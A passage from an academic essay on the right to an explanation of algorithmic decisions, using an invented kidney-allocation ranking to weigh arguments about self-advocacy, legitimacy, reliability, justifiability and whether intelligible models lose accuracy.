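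A counterfactual explanation would be more direct. The patient could learn from it that she would have come first if she had been registered with another clinic, which would be excellent evidence for a complaint. But it would be worse as advice, because patients who followed it would leave the small clinic without becoming any healthier. Vredenburgh prefers to tell people what causes good results, partly to discourage this sort of gaming.

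Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, has a different worry about counterfactual explanations. She imagines a child-protection algorithm that tells parents what they must do to get a child back, such as moving house or giving up alcohol. Parents would have little choice but to obey, and without the reasons they could not question the advice. It would help them get their child back, but it would also give the state more power over how they live. The kidney patient would not be given orders of this kind, but the example shows why it matters that Vredenburgh includes the reasons for a rule as well as how to satisfy it.

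### Does explaining decisions make them worse?

Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) argue that the interest in self-advocacy cannot support a general right to explanation. In their view, an explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that someone independent can check it. But Cordasco and Véliz argue that where people have to discover the criteria for a good decision and cannot state them in advance, reliable and verifiable explanations require giving up some accuracy. They think human decisions involve this trade-off and AI systems face a similar one.

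An experienced panel choosing a hospital's head of surgery may recognise a good candidate without being able to list everything that impressed it. If the panel could rely only on reasons that a rejected candidate could check, it would probably choose by years of service and number of publications, and might appoint a worse surgeon.

The objection applies to part of the kidney decision. A model that predicts survival may find patterns in test results that no doctor has thought of, and patients could die if the network had to give up every pattern it could not explain. But the network can choose how to balance survival against waiting time and publish that choice, so the objection does little to weaken the patient's claim to know the network's priorities. It is strongest for the factors used to predict survival, which included the clinic.

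Vredenburgh could reply that she asks only for a rule that roughly describes the predictions, not a full account of them. But a rough rule is likely to be least reliable for unusual patients, whom the system is also most likely to have misjudged. She could also reply that some loss of accuracy is tolerable. That may well be true in hiring, but in kidney allocation some patients would die sooner under a less accurate system, and they could reasonably object to losing that time so that others could have better explanations.

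So Cordasco and Véliz seem to be right that self-advocacy does not give everyone a claim to a detailed explanation of every prediction. But they accept that institutions sometimes owe people a detailed explanation (a "thick" one, in their terms) on grounds of legality, fairness or trust. The patient can ask for one on the grounds that it is unfair to hold her clinic's history against her.

### Would other safeguards do the job better?

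Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, are sceptical about nearly all versions of the right, including the right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained. They argue that in most cases such a right is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what its supporters want.

The kidney case could illustrate all of these. If the network regularly compared its rankings across clinics, it would find and correct the fault without explaining anything to the patient. If the system were too complex for anyone to trace, she would have a right to an explanation that no one could give. And even if the network could explain its decision to each patient, spending the same money on testing might prevent more mistakes.

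Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that an individual decision was unjustified, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right.

The obvious reply is that nobody can tell in advance which cases these are. Most criminal defendants who examine the evidence against them find no decisive error, but that is a poor reason to show them the evidence only when an error is likely. A right to reasons on request also takes little work to honour if few people ask. British employment law, for instance, requires employers to give reasons for a dismissal on request.

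This reply works better for people than for machines. A manager who has dismissed someone can usually say why, so the duty to explain takes almost no effort until somebody asks. With an opaque system, most of the cost may come before anyone asks, because the network has to buy or build a system it can explain, even if no patient ever wants to know. If explanations are valuable only for catching mistakes, and audits would catch more of them for the same money, the objection succeeds.

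Vredenburgh thinks people should be able not only to catch mistakes but also to have an informed say in what the rules are. Her example is American agencies, which have to publish the reasons for a proposed rule before they ask for comments. Without those reasons, most people asked how to regulate internet providers, for example, would not know what to consider. Similarly, a patient who does not know that the network gives more weight to longer survival than to longer waiting cannot argue that the balance is wrong. An audit would not help her, because the auditor would normally check whether the system follows the network's priorities, not whether patients agree with them.

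Karlan and Kugelberg also object that supporters of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions in other areas of policy. This may be true of some, but Vredenburgh explicitly applies her argument to any institution that people cannot avoid and whose fairness depends on people advocating for themselves. She agrees that an explanation cannot overturn a decision without an appeals process, but an appeals process is little use to people who can't tell whether they should appeal.

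### Trust and incomplete consent

Another argument starts from the patient's consent. When she joined the waiting list, she presumably agreed to let the network use her medical records. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, point out that people consent to a use of their data under some description. The network might have told her, for example, that a computer would use her records to match her with donors.

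With machine learning, such a description is bound to be incomplete. Even the developers may not know beforehand which data will matter or what the system will infer from them, since they use the system to find this out. On the traditional view, consent is valuable because it protects people's control over their own lives, so consent given in such ignorance seems worthless. Kim and Routledge suggest another view, drawn from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's work on medicine. Nobody can tell a patient about every risk of a treatment either, so a doctor who asks for consent is also inviting the patient to trust her about things neither of them can foresee. Inviting trust, like making a promise, commits a person to being ready to answer for what happens later. Kim and Routledge think that for an organisation that uses algorithms, this includes being ready to explain.

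They derive two rights from this. People the system has harmed or wronged have a right to a "remedial" explanation. One of their examples is Jamie Hansson, who applied for an Apple credit card in 2019 and received a credit limit one-twentieth of her husband's, although the couple filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A company representative blamed the algorithm. People who have not been harmed have a right to an "updating" explanation, so they can decide whether to keep trusting the organisation with their data.

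The kidney patient would have trouble claiming the first right. She did not get the kidney, but most people on the list miss out each time without being wronged, and she cannot show that the network wronged her until she knows why she ranked ninth. She would have to start with an updating explanation and hope that it revealed a wrong. The right to an updating explanation is more valuable to people who can take their data elsewhere, such as someone deciding whether to stop using a job-search website. Kim and Routledge also acknowledge that a right to explanation loses much of its basis where an organisation does not need consent, which may be true of some public bodies.

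The argument is stronger in commercial settings. Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025), in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, make a similar case about lending and report new evidence that the public wants explanations when lenders turn people down. Public demand does not prove a moral right, but a lender that asks for its customers' trust can hardly call their wish to know unreasonable. The objection about self-advocacy does not apply to this argument, because Cordasco and Véliz themselves name trust as one ground on which organisations may owe explanations.

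### What the network owes the public

The explanation discussed so far has been for the patient, but Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the whole political community.

He is concerned with power, by which he means the ability to shape other people's lives when they can't shape yours in return. AI can concentrate this power. American courts, for example, use a program called COMPAS to help decide whether to detain people before trial. The head of the company that makes it could tell the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness, which might affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Previously, nobody could have changed so many decisions without going through legislatures or courts.

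Lazar thinks that using power for good purposes is not normally enough to justify it, since people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. Power also has to be legitimate, meaning that those who hold it stay within limits, apply known rules consistently and answer to others when they do not. They also need proper authority, which he thinks comes from being authorised by the people they have power over, usually through democratic processes.

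Lazar then argues that both conditions require publicity, meaning that people must be able to find out whether they are met. One reason is practical, since nobody can hold officials to a standard without knowing whether they are keeping to it. But Lazar also thinks publicity is part of what legitimacy and authority are. He imagines a town that secretly picks a thousand litter constables at random and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish, but he can't show that the town appointed him. Lazar thinks the order gives you no reason to obey, so the town has failed to give its constables any authority.

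That seems plausible for authority but is less clear for legitimacy. A network that treated all its patients consistently would be doing so even if they could not know it. Lazar answers that people who cannot tell whether they are being treated as equals do not have equal standing, because social relationships depend partly on how people understand them. A critic might reply that they do have equal standing but cannot verify it. Even then, the practical reason alone shows that the public needs some way to check.

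To pass this check, the powerful must be able to explain their decisions in terms that a reasonably competent citizen could follow. They only have to do so if someone asks, and it is often enough to explain the system as a whole. The patient is a member of the community and the decision affects her directly, so the network owes her an explanation too. If the kidney had gone to the right person by an improper procedure, Lazar thinks that someone in the patient's position might have no valid complaint of her own, but that the public clearly would, because it has a right to determine who exercises power and how.

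What Lazar requires is also more technical than anything Vredenburgh would have the network send to the patient. For the kidney system, his requirements would include a record of who authorised the network to allocate organs and who allowed the developer to influence the rules. The network would have to show what data it trained the system on, and whether two patients who differed only in race would receive the same rank. It would also have to say whether small changes in a record could reverse the result, whether an equally accurate model would have produced a very different list, and whether the system had mistaken a correlation for a cause. Checking for that last mistake could easily lead to the clinic. So an explanation that someone else reads might protect the patient better than the one addressed to her.

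Lazar allows the public's representatives to receive some explanations on its behalf. An army that uses AI should explain its decisions in private to the people who oversee it, but not to the enemy. A hospital network could likewise share details that would let clinics manipulate the list only with its overseers. This makes it easier to reply to Karlan and Kugelberg, who also reject a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. If they would prefer a regulator that investigates the system, its rules and its effects, that is one way for the network to explain itself to the public. Their objection still counts against a personal right of each citizen to such an explanation, but Lazar's view does not require that right.

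Lazar's argument also covers some private organisations. Many companies exercise power only in the sense that the public allows them to operate. Others do something on the public's behalf that the state could have done itself, and he thinks much the same standards apply to them as to public bodies. A private network that distributes donated organs would fall into this second group.

### Proper procedures and acceptable reasons

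In 2020, because of the pandemic, the British government cancelled the A-level exams that decide university places and assigned grades with an algorithm that took account of each school's past results. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Pamuk argues that this system met Lazar's conditions, because the education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on any legally prohibited ground. Yet there was a public outcry, and two senior officials resigned.

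Pamuk concludes that a government adopting an algorithm should do more than follow proper procedures. The algorithm creates new winners and losers, much as a change to welfare benefits does, and the government should defend it as it would any other policy. In this defence, which Pamuk calls a "system-level justification", the government would explain what it set the system up to achieve, how it traded one kind of error against another and who gained or lost as a result. In the A-levels case, officials had wanted to prevent grade inflation. Once people knew this, they could see which choices had hurt state schools and who had made them.

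Lazar is closer to this than Pamuk suggests, since he also says that officials should reveal the value judgements built into a system so that the public can reject them. But Pamuk's example shows that people could know a system was authorised and consistent and still lack what they most needed to judge it. The equivalent for the kidney network would be to say openly how many years of waiting it treats as equal to one year of expected survival, show how this affects different groups of patients, and defend the result at a public meeting.

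The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure makes a similar demand, drawing on John Rawls's idea of "public reason", which holds that power should rest on reasons that citizens with different religious and moral beliefs could accept. Maclure infers that the law should require organisations to show that they can explain and justify automated decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities. Lazar thinks such reasons would not be enough, because he also wants to know how the decision came about and whether the right people made it. Pamuk worries that theories of public reason leave citizens too little to do, since they measure a decision against an ideal of what reasonable people could accept instead of letting actual people argue about it.

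Critics of explanation requirements often say that human minds are opaque too, and that the reasons people give for their decisions may be rationalisations. Maclure replies that this compares an AI system with an isolated brain, whereas human decisions in institutions are social. A judge, for instance, hears arguments from both sides, writes an opinion and may have to defend it before a higher court, so what went on in her head matters less. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* adds that people can often explain a human decision even if the decision-maker gives no reasons, because they know the habits and norms around her. If transplant coordinators had been passing over patients from the small clinic, a colleague could probably have guessed why. Nobody has such background knowledge about a correlation that a computer found in thousands of records.

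Da Silva argues, against Maclure, that public reason does not require strong explainability in medicine. Administrative bodies can check whether a medical AI system is accurate and safe, and Da Silva thinks this can meet the proper political standards. The argument is persuasive for a tool that detects tumours, since a later test can show whether it was right. A regulator could also test how well the kidney system predicts survival. But the test would not show that survival should count for more than waiting, and citizens with different moral beliefs are likely to disagree about that. (Maclure accepts that there are institutional answers to the problem of explainability as well as technical ones, so the two may not be very far apart.)

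Lazar similarly concedes that a patient may prefer a treatment that works to one that doctors can explain, because trials can measure how well it works and because the doctor and the patient want the same thing. The second reason doesn't hold for the kidney ranking, even though that also happens in a hospital. The network has to serve everyone on the list, and what is best for one patient is often worse for another.

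### Judging outcomes instead

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations of automated decisions would help people pursue their goals, judge whether a decision was fair and detect wider harm to society. But she doubts whether anyone can provide explanations that would do all this.

She begins with "difference makers", factors without which the decision would have gone the other way. If a bank refuses an applicant a mortgage because she has no long record of repaying loans, the missing record is a difference maker. Knowing this, the applicant can see what to change, but not whether the bank is being fair. The record may matter because it is evidence that people repay their debts, or only because it is correlated with being rich. To find out which, the applicant needs to know *why* the missing record made a difference.

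The same question applies to the patient's clinic. It may have lowered her rank because its patients receive poor care after a transplant, which would at least be relevant to how long she will live. Or the clinic may be so small that a few unlucky deaths distorted the data. These problems call for different remedies, and knowing only that the clinic affected her rank is not enough to tell which problem occurred.

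Taylor raises three problems for a right to such explanations. First, difference makers may be impossible to extract from complex systems. Second, the computer may have no reasons to give, and Taylor compares asking for them to blaming a tree for dropping a branch on your car. Third, banks, hospitals and governments would have to accept far more scrutiny to satisfy the right than anyone ever applied to a human bank manager.

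The first problem depends on the system. Changing the clinic on the patient's record would reveal that difference maker, but how far more elaborate methods can be trusted is a separate question. On the third problem, Vredenburgh lists existing duties to give reasons, which show that scrutiny is not new. But these duties are often modest. American lenders, for example, have to give only the "principal reasons" for turning someone down. Taylor is right that an explanation good enough to judge a whole system for fairness would require much more. She treats this as a reason why the case for the right has to be very strong, not as a decisive objection.

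The second problem seems the most serious, but that depends on whose reasons the patient is asking for. Even if a computer has no reason for ranking her ninth, the network can have reasons for using the system, preferring longer survival and letting clinic results count. Taylor considers whether a system might have reasons "by proxy" in this way, and replies that organisations usually keep their reasons hidden too. But they choose to do so, and she says that if a secretive company became more open, people could reasonably ask for its reasons. If nobody at the network ever had a reason for counting the clinic, the network can investigate the clinic's effect on the ranking and then defend or remove it. This is enough for the normative explanation Vredenburgh wants, which is about whether a rule is appropriate and does not require a computer to have motives.

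Taylor proposes judging opaque systems by their outcomes. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than on what misogynists think. On this approach, if a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to justify a political response, whether or not anyone knows why it does so. She admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can serve fairness or individual autonomy.

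They would certainly have helped in the kidney case. A count of transplants by clinic might have exposed the problem years before any patient asked for an explanation. But a low count would not prove that the system was unfair. Patients at the small clinic may be older or sicker, and then even a fair system might offer them fewer kidneys. To find out, someone would have to ask why the system ranked them so low, and the network would have to decide whether the reason was good enough.

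## Can reliability or an independent justification replace understanding?

Doctors already judge many treatments by their outcomes. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. If the kidney system had passed tests as strict as those for a new drug, the hospital network might argue that nobody needs to understand it either. Or it might argue that people can examine the rankings and show that they are fair without knowing how the system produced them. If either argument works, the network can be accountable for a ranking that it cannot explain.

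### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London used the comparison with drugs in 2019 to argue against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. He thinks that expecting experts to explain their advice suits engineering, where people know most of the relevant causes and can explain why a bridge will carry its load. In medicine, a theory about why a treatment works is often less certain than the evidence that it does. Surgeons used to perform radical mastectomies because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. The theory was easy to explain, but clinical trials showed that it was false.

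London wants regulators to approve AI systems for specific tasks, as they approve drugs for specific conditions, after trials that compare them with current practice. He thinks choosing a less accurate model just because it is simpler will lead to more deaths, unless patients gain something else that makes up for its mistakes.

A well-known case raises a problem for this proposal. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated people with asthma as less likely to die than average. This was correct in the data, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home might have killed people. London replies that deciding whom to send home is a different task from predicting deaths, and that nobody had tested the system for it.

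That is true, but somebody has to notice that the task is different. The researchers found the problem because they had also trained a model with readable rules on the same data, and one of its rules linked asthma to lower risk. More records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the neural network's predictions. A trial in which doctors acted on the predictions could have exposed the mistake, though perhaps only after it had harmed someone.

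### When a track record justifies a belief

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give a more exact account of why people can trust a system they do not understand. They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing there is a tree outside without knowing any optics.

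Durán and Jongsma apply reliabilism to AI under the name "computational reliabilism". In their example, hospital staff are justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose calculated by a system that gets doses right most of the time, even though nobody can follow the calculation. They judge a system's reliability by four indicators from Durán and Formanek's earlier work on computer simulations.

| Indicator | What people check | How the network might check it |
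| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification and validation | Whether the results match known solutions and real data | Compare predicted survival with how long patients lived |
| Robustness analysis | Whether a result depends on some quirk of the model | Change the model slightly and see whether the ranking changes |
| History of use | Where such systems have succeeded or failed | Review results from other hospitals |
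| Expert knowledge | Whether specialists endorse the system | Ask kidney specialists to assess a sample of rankings |

Durán and Jongsma doubt that transparency would give staff better grounds for trust. By transparency they mean a second program that displays, for instance, which features of a mole led the first program to diagnose skin cancer. But someone must then show that the second program is right about the first, so the same problem of trust arises again. This is a good objection to post hoc explanation, but it has less force against a model simple enough for people to read directly, since there is no second program to check.

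Durán and Jongsma also conclude that reliability is necessary for acting on a system's results but not sufficient. Suppose a reliable system detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Out of caution, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. The prediction does not settle which of them is right. In the kidney case, a good track record could justify the coordinator in believing that one patient would live nine years longer than another, but she would still need a reason to think that nine extra years outweigh a longer wait.

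### What a good average can hide

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that a reliable algorithm can become unreliable. They imagine a system that is right to diagnose cancer more readily in people who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the system may start sending people from the same area for unnecessary surgery. This is hard to spot because removing a harmless tumour looks like successful treatment. They think only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment. They also note that aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data.

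Even if the kidney system were frozen, the patients and clinics would still change. The small clinic might have hired better doctors since the developer collected the training data. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* gives two main reasons to worry about opacity in medicine. Opacity can make it harder to ensure that a model works outside the setting where it was developed, and it can make doctors and machines worse at deciding together. Véliz and colleagues similarly warn that people tend to overestimate automated systems, and the philosopher Stefan Buijsman has argued that reliability also depends on how people use a system.

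Average accuracy can also hide errors that affect the patient. Suppose that 25 of the network's 5,000 patients attend her clinic. The system could be wrong about all 25 and still be right 99.5% of the time if it were right about everyone else. Checking each clinic separately would help, but the network learns how long people live with a new kidney only if they get one. If the system keeps patients from the small clinic near the bottom of the list, few of them will receive a kidney, and the network will have little evidence that the system was wrong about them.

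Drug trials avoid this problem because researchers choose at random who receives the drug. The network could occasionally ignore the ranking and choose at random too, but then it would sometimes give a kidney to a patient whose claim it considered weaker. Testing is still useful, but this problem makes "tested as strictly as a drug" a much harder standard to meet for a system that decides whom to treat than for one that reads scans.

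Véliz and colleagues also worry that opaque systems hide value judgements. If a system recommends chemotherapy, the patient may be unable to tell how it weighs pain against a longer life. Durán and Jongsma would have the system offer several treatments so that the patient can choose by her own values. That is a reasonable answer for chemotherapy, but it does not work for allocating kidneys, because patients cannot choose their own place on the waiting list.

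### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Perhaps the network should defend the ranking itself instead of the system's track record. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want to interpret an algorithm for another purpose, such as justifying its use or preventing discrimination. Interpretation is only one way to do these things, and treating it as the goal distracts people from the others. For instance, an auditor can look for discrimination by comparing results, without interpreting the model.

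Krishnan also thinks that the causes of an output often have little to do with its justification. According to a summary by Pedeferri (2021), also called *Against Interpretability*, she compares giving a causal account of a neural network to answering a request for your reasons by describing how your neurons fired. This is convincing about the numbers inside a network but less so about other causes, because "your clinic lowered your rank" is a causal statement that would matter a great deal to the patient. Krishnan says she has not made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability.

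Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) develop the idea most fully in *Justifiability and AI*. They use the distinction between motivating reasons, which led to a decision, and normative reasons, which count in favour of it. An explanation is supposed to give motivating reasons. In their view, the usual post hoc methods cannot do this because they fit a simpler model to the output afterwards. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can supply by moral argument without examining the system's internal workings. Babic and colleagues therefore conclude that people can trust a system that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

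Part of their case is that trust and understanding can each exist without the other. Paracetamol is their example of trust without understanding, since people take it because of trials, regulators and doctors, although scientists still do not fully know how it works. Their example of understanding without trust is an imagined algorithm for allocating organs. It is simple and readable, and it weighs legitimate factors properly, but it also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if she drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less.

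Babic and colleagues then turn to a kidney queue much like the network's, in which a patient called Tom asks why he is ranked so low. They would answer by considering how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how long he might live compared with others, rather than by describing the model. They would also consider limits that hold regardless of the benefits, such as a ban on using race.

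In an extreme version, the queue contains 50 Black patients in their twenties in good health and 50 White patients in their fifties in poor health. The system puts every White patient ahead of every Black one, and Tom, who is Black, comes 57th. This order seems hard to justify, and people can see the problem without knowing how the system works. Someone could defend the order as the result of a fair lottery. Babic and colleagues think a lottery might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency, but not normally for organs. They leave open whether a justification should be based on the procedure, the outcomes or both.

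They do not think institutions owe a justification for every decision, such as each trade a financial algorithm makes. But a patient who misses out on a scarce treatment might claim one as a right, partly because requiring it forces the powerful to give reasons that others can challenge, and partly because giving it acknowledges that her needs matter.

This still requires a good deal of intelligibility. Babic and colleagues say that justifications should be transparent and accessible, and they doubt that machines should write them. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, define justifiability as an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct. They argue that justifiability serves fairness, trust and the ability to challenge decisions better than openness about the algorithm's inner workings. On both views, the patient need not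 learn what caused her rank, but somebody must be able to give her reasons for it that she can understand.

### Was this patient treated according to the justification?

Suppose the network publishes results showing that kidneys mostly go to people who will live a long time with them, that long waits count in a patient's favor, and that no racial group does worse than its members' health would predict. This justifies the overall pattern, but the patient wants to know whether the network followed that pattern in her case, and the results don't show this.

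Suppose an opaque algorithm for allocating kidneys penalizes patients who drive red sports cars. Ten of 1,000 patients drive one, and the penalty lowers each driver's chance of getting a kidney this year from 30% to 27%. Together, the ten lose an average of 0.3 of a kidney, which nobody would notice in the results. Babic and colleagues use the penalty to show that understanding an algorithm does not guarantee trust in it. But people lose trust in their algorithm because they can see what is wrong with it, and they would go on trusting it if it were opaque.

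Babic and colleagues can reasonably reply that they ask for a justification of Tom's own place, not only of the whole queue. If a panel of doctors had assessed the kidney patient's prospects independently, it would have found them good and seen no justification for ninth place. The panel could have corrected her rank without finding out about the clinic. So looking for an independent justification can reveal some errors that nobody can explain.

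An independent justification works less well when more than one decision would be defensible. For example, reasonable people could disagree about whether to prioritize a 61-year-old patient who has waited four years or a 58-year-old who has waited three. If the system always settles such close cases against patients from a small clinic, a panel could justify each decision separately, but the clinic's patients would still have been treated unfairly. An auditor might find the pattern if there were enough cases. With a single patient, there may be no pattern to find, and the auditor would have to know what caused the decision to discover that an irrelevant fact had settled it.

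The panel also needs an independent way to reach the right answer. If the system predicts survival better than any doctor, a low estimate may reflect either something the doctors missed or a mistake by the system. Doctors who simply accept the estimate no longer provide an independent justification.

Babic and colleagues compare justification with an appeal in American courts. An appeal judge generally accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the stated reasons are sound. She does not investigate whether the trial judge, a former prosecutor, secretly favours the police. But Babic and colleagues admit in a footnote that she would care about evidence that the trial judge took a bribe. A bribe matters even if the ruling was correct, because the losing side was entitled to a judge who decided on the merits. The kidney patient could make a similar complaint if the clinic's name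 settled her rank.

The comparison is also imperfect because the appeal judge reads an opinion written by the trial judge, who has to rule consistently with it in later cases. When the network's staff write a justification for an opaque ranking, the reasons they give may have played no part in the ranking and may not predict the next one.

Some of the examples in *Justifiability and AI* seem to require causal knowledge. In one, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first, and Black patients turn out to be four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. Babic and colleagues say that the policy may still be justified if the White patients really are sicker, but perhaps not if doctors are worse at recognising illness in Black patients. So the hospital has to find out what caused the imbalance before it can tell whether the policy is justified, though it could do this by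 re-examining patients instead of inspecting a model.

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, propose that an organisation publish its algorithm's goal, a measure of how far the algorithm achieves that goal, and evidence for the measure. They think this can help to justify both the use of the algorithm and each decision that follows from it. It would give the patient a published standard to hold the network to, but like the general explanation Vredenburgh proposes, it would leave out an effect of the patient's clinic that nobody had intended or noticed.

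### Should people ask more of machines than of each other?

A human coordinator might also have passed the patient over for a bad reason and sincerely given a good one. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the far-right pair much more often than the far-left one. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them. Psychologists call it confabulation when people give a false account of their own behaviour and believe it.

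In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) review evidence that much human decision-making is opaque. They worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard, possibly because people overestimate how transparent humans are. The argument is that if society accepts decisions from people whose reasons it cannot check, it should also accept them from machines that are no more opaque.

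Research described in a British Psychological Society digest supports part of this. The researchers argue that people overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers, and that demanding more transparency from algorithms that are "inscrutable yet more accurate" may harm society. The digest accepts this but stresses that somebody has to show that the algorithm is more accurate in fields like hiring and healthcare.

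In *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard under which algorithms need to be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation, though not always. The kidney case suggests some reasons to agree with them. A prejudiced coordinator affects the patients she deals with, and the coordinator on the next shift may not share her prejudice, but a single system ranks everyone and so repeats the same mistake every time. The network can also choose what software to buy, whereas nobody can redesign a coordinator's brain.

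Confabulation may also be a reason to hold people to a higher standard. If a coordinator can be sincere but wrong about why she made a decision, the network should compare her decisions across similar patients and perhaps hide irrelevant details from her. Nisbett and Wilson's results do not show that those affected should accept weaker safeguards.

Even a single standard for humans and AI would require reasons from the network. An article on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, argues for keeping the existing human standard when public agencies use AI. The agency would remain fully responsible for the decision, and people could question it about its reasons in ordinary language, but it would not have to reveal any mathematics. Under this standard the patient would get reasons from the network, as she would from a coordinator, though she would have no more guarantee than before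 that they were the real ones.

### Are intelligible models less accurate?

All this matters less if the network can buy a readable system that works just as well. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that it often can. A readable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful because it is what the model computes. Rudin also thinks that complex models often have no real advantage when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as someone's age or test results. She and her colleagues wrote a short list of rules that predicts whether police will rearrest a defendant, based on age, sex and past offences. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, the proprietary program that American courts use.

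In the pneumonia case, too, a model that doctors could understand was about as accurate as the best opaque methods. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues used a model that adds up a separate score for each factor, and for some pairs of factors, so that doctors could see what asthma contributed and correct it. In 2024 Rudin and colleagues argued that many models often fit the same data almost equally well, which makes it more likely that one of them is simple.

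But the evidence does not support a general rule. Babic and colleagues favour readable models where they work, but think an equally good one may be hard to find, or may not exist, for images, free text or very detailed health records. Nobody has a readable substitute for a leading language model. Simplicity can also make a model less fair. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2019 that, under certain assumptions, making a simple model more complex can improve both its accuracy and its treatment of a disadvantaged group.

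Grote and Buchholz think people can resolve the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability once they specify the field and purpose. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, adds that a formal trade-off between two measurements does not directly imply a conflict between the values behind them. For instance, a model may score slightly lower on old records but still lead to better decisions because doctors can tell when to overrule it.

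The network's records probably consist mostly of ages, diagnoses, dates and blood tests, so it should at least try a readable model before it accepts an opaque one. It could also use an opaque model to predict survival and a published formula to weigh survival against waiting time. People would then still make the moral trade-off, even if they could not follow the prediction.

### Counting the errors that remain

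Even if the readable system turns out to be less accurate, it may leave fewer people with a wrong decision, because people can find and challenge its mistakes more easily. In the following invented example, each system makes 10,000 decisions.

| | Opaque system | Intelligible system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong decisions at first | 800 | 1,200 |
| Share corrected on appeal | 10% | 50% |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 720 | 600 |

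If *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong and *c* is the share of those errors that appeals correct, the share that stays wrong is *e*(1 − *c*). This is 0.08 × 0.9 = 7.2% for the opaque system and 0.12 × 0.5 = 6% for the intelligible one. In this example, the intelligible system leaves fewer decisions wrong as long as appeals correct more than 40% of its errors.

That may be difficult. To correct half of the errors, the network would need, for example, 62.5% of the people it had wronged to appeal and 80% of those appeals to succeed. If only one in five appealed and all of them won, 960 errors would remain, and the opaque system would have fewer. Appeals can also overturn correct decisions. If appeals corrected half of the intelligible system's errors but overturned 2% of its 8,800 correct decisions, they would add 176 errors to the remaining 600, for a total of 776. The opaque system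 would then have fewer errors, provided that its own appeals overturned fewer than 56 correct decisions.

But a successful appeal can help more than one person. If the patient's complaint led the network to remove a fault that caused 300 of the 1,200 errors, the next 10,000 decisions would include 900 errors before any corrections. Audits could have the same effect on an opaque system, and the network can count the errors that audits correct as part of *c*.

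Timing also matters, because a surgeon cannot take back a transplanted kidney the way a welfare office can repay money months later. Unless someone finds the mistake in the hours before the operation, an appeal can only improve the patient's chances of getting the next kidney. Initial accuracy therefore matters more in organ allocation than in most other decisions, and so does the coordinator's ability to spot a mistake before she offers the kidney to someone else.

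The calculation treats every error as equally serious and assumes that people can recognise errors. They can recognise a wrong dialysis date in a record, and sometimes a survival estimate that proves badly wrong. But if someone complains that the system gives too little weight to four years of waiting, nobody can count that as an error until people agree on how much weight those years should have.

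## Are moral judgements different from factual predictions?

Later events can show whether an AI system was right about a tumour, or about how long a patient would live with a new kidney. But they can't show whether the recipient had a better claim to the kidney than the patient ranked ninth, because she could live for thirty years with a kidney that should have gone to someone else.

Trusting a system because it is reliable requires knowing how often it has been right, which is hard to know for moral verdicts. Most important decisions involve both factual and moral judgements. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, DeVita separates the factual part of these decisions, such as a patient's diagnosis and test results, from the moral part, which concerns how to treat people and what they might be owed. If the kidney system produces only a ranking, the network cannot easily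 test even the factual part, because a low rank may reflect either a poor prognosis or the small weight the system gives to time spent waiting.

### Two rules with the same record

Suppose a committee used to choose between the two leading candidates for each kidney, and the network tests its new system on 1,000 of those old decisions. Without ever writing it down, the committee had followed Rule A, which gives a candidate one point for each year she is likely to live with the kidney and one for each year she has waited. The system has learned Rule B. This is the same, except that it first multiplies the expected years by a weight for quality of life, which is 0.7 for someone who uses a wheelchair and 1 for everyone else. The rules can disagree about two patients like these:

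| | Expected years | Years waited | Rule A | Rule B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
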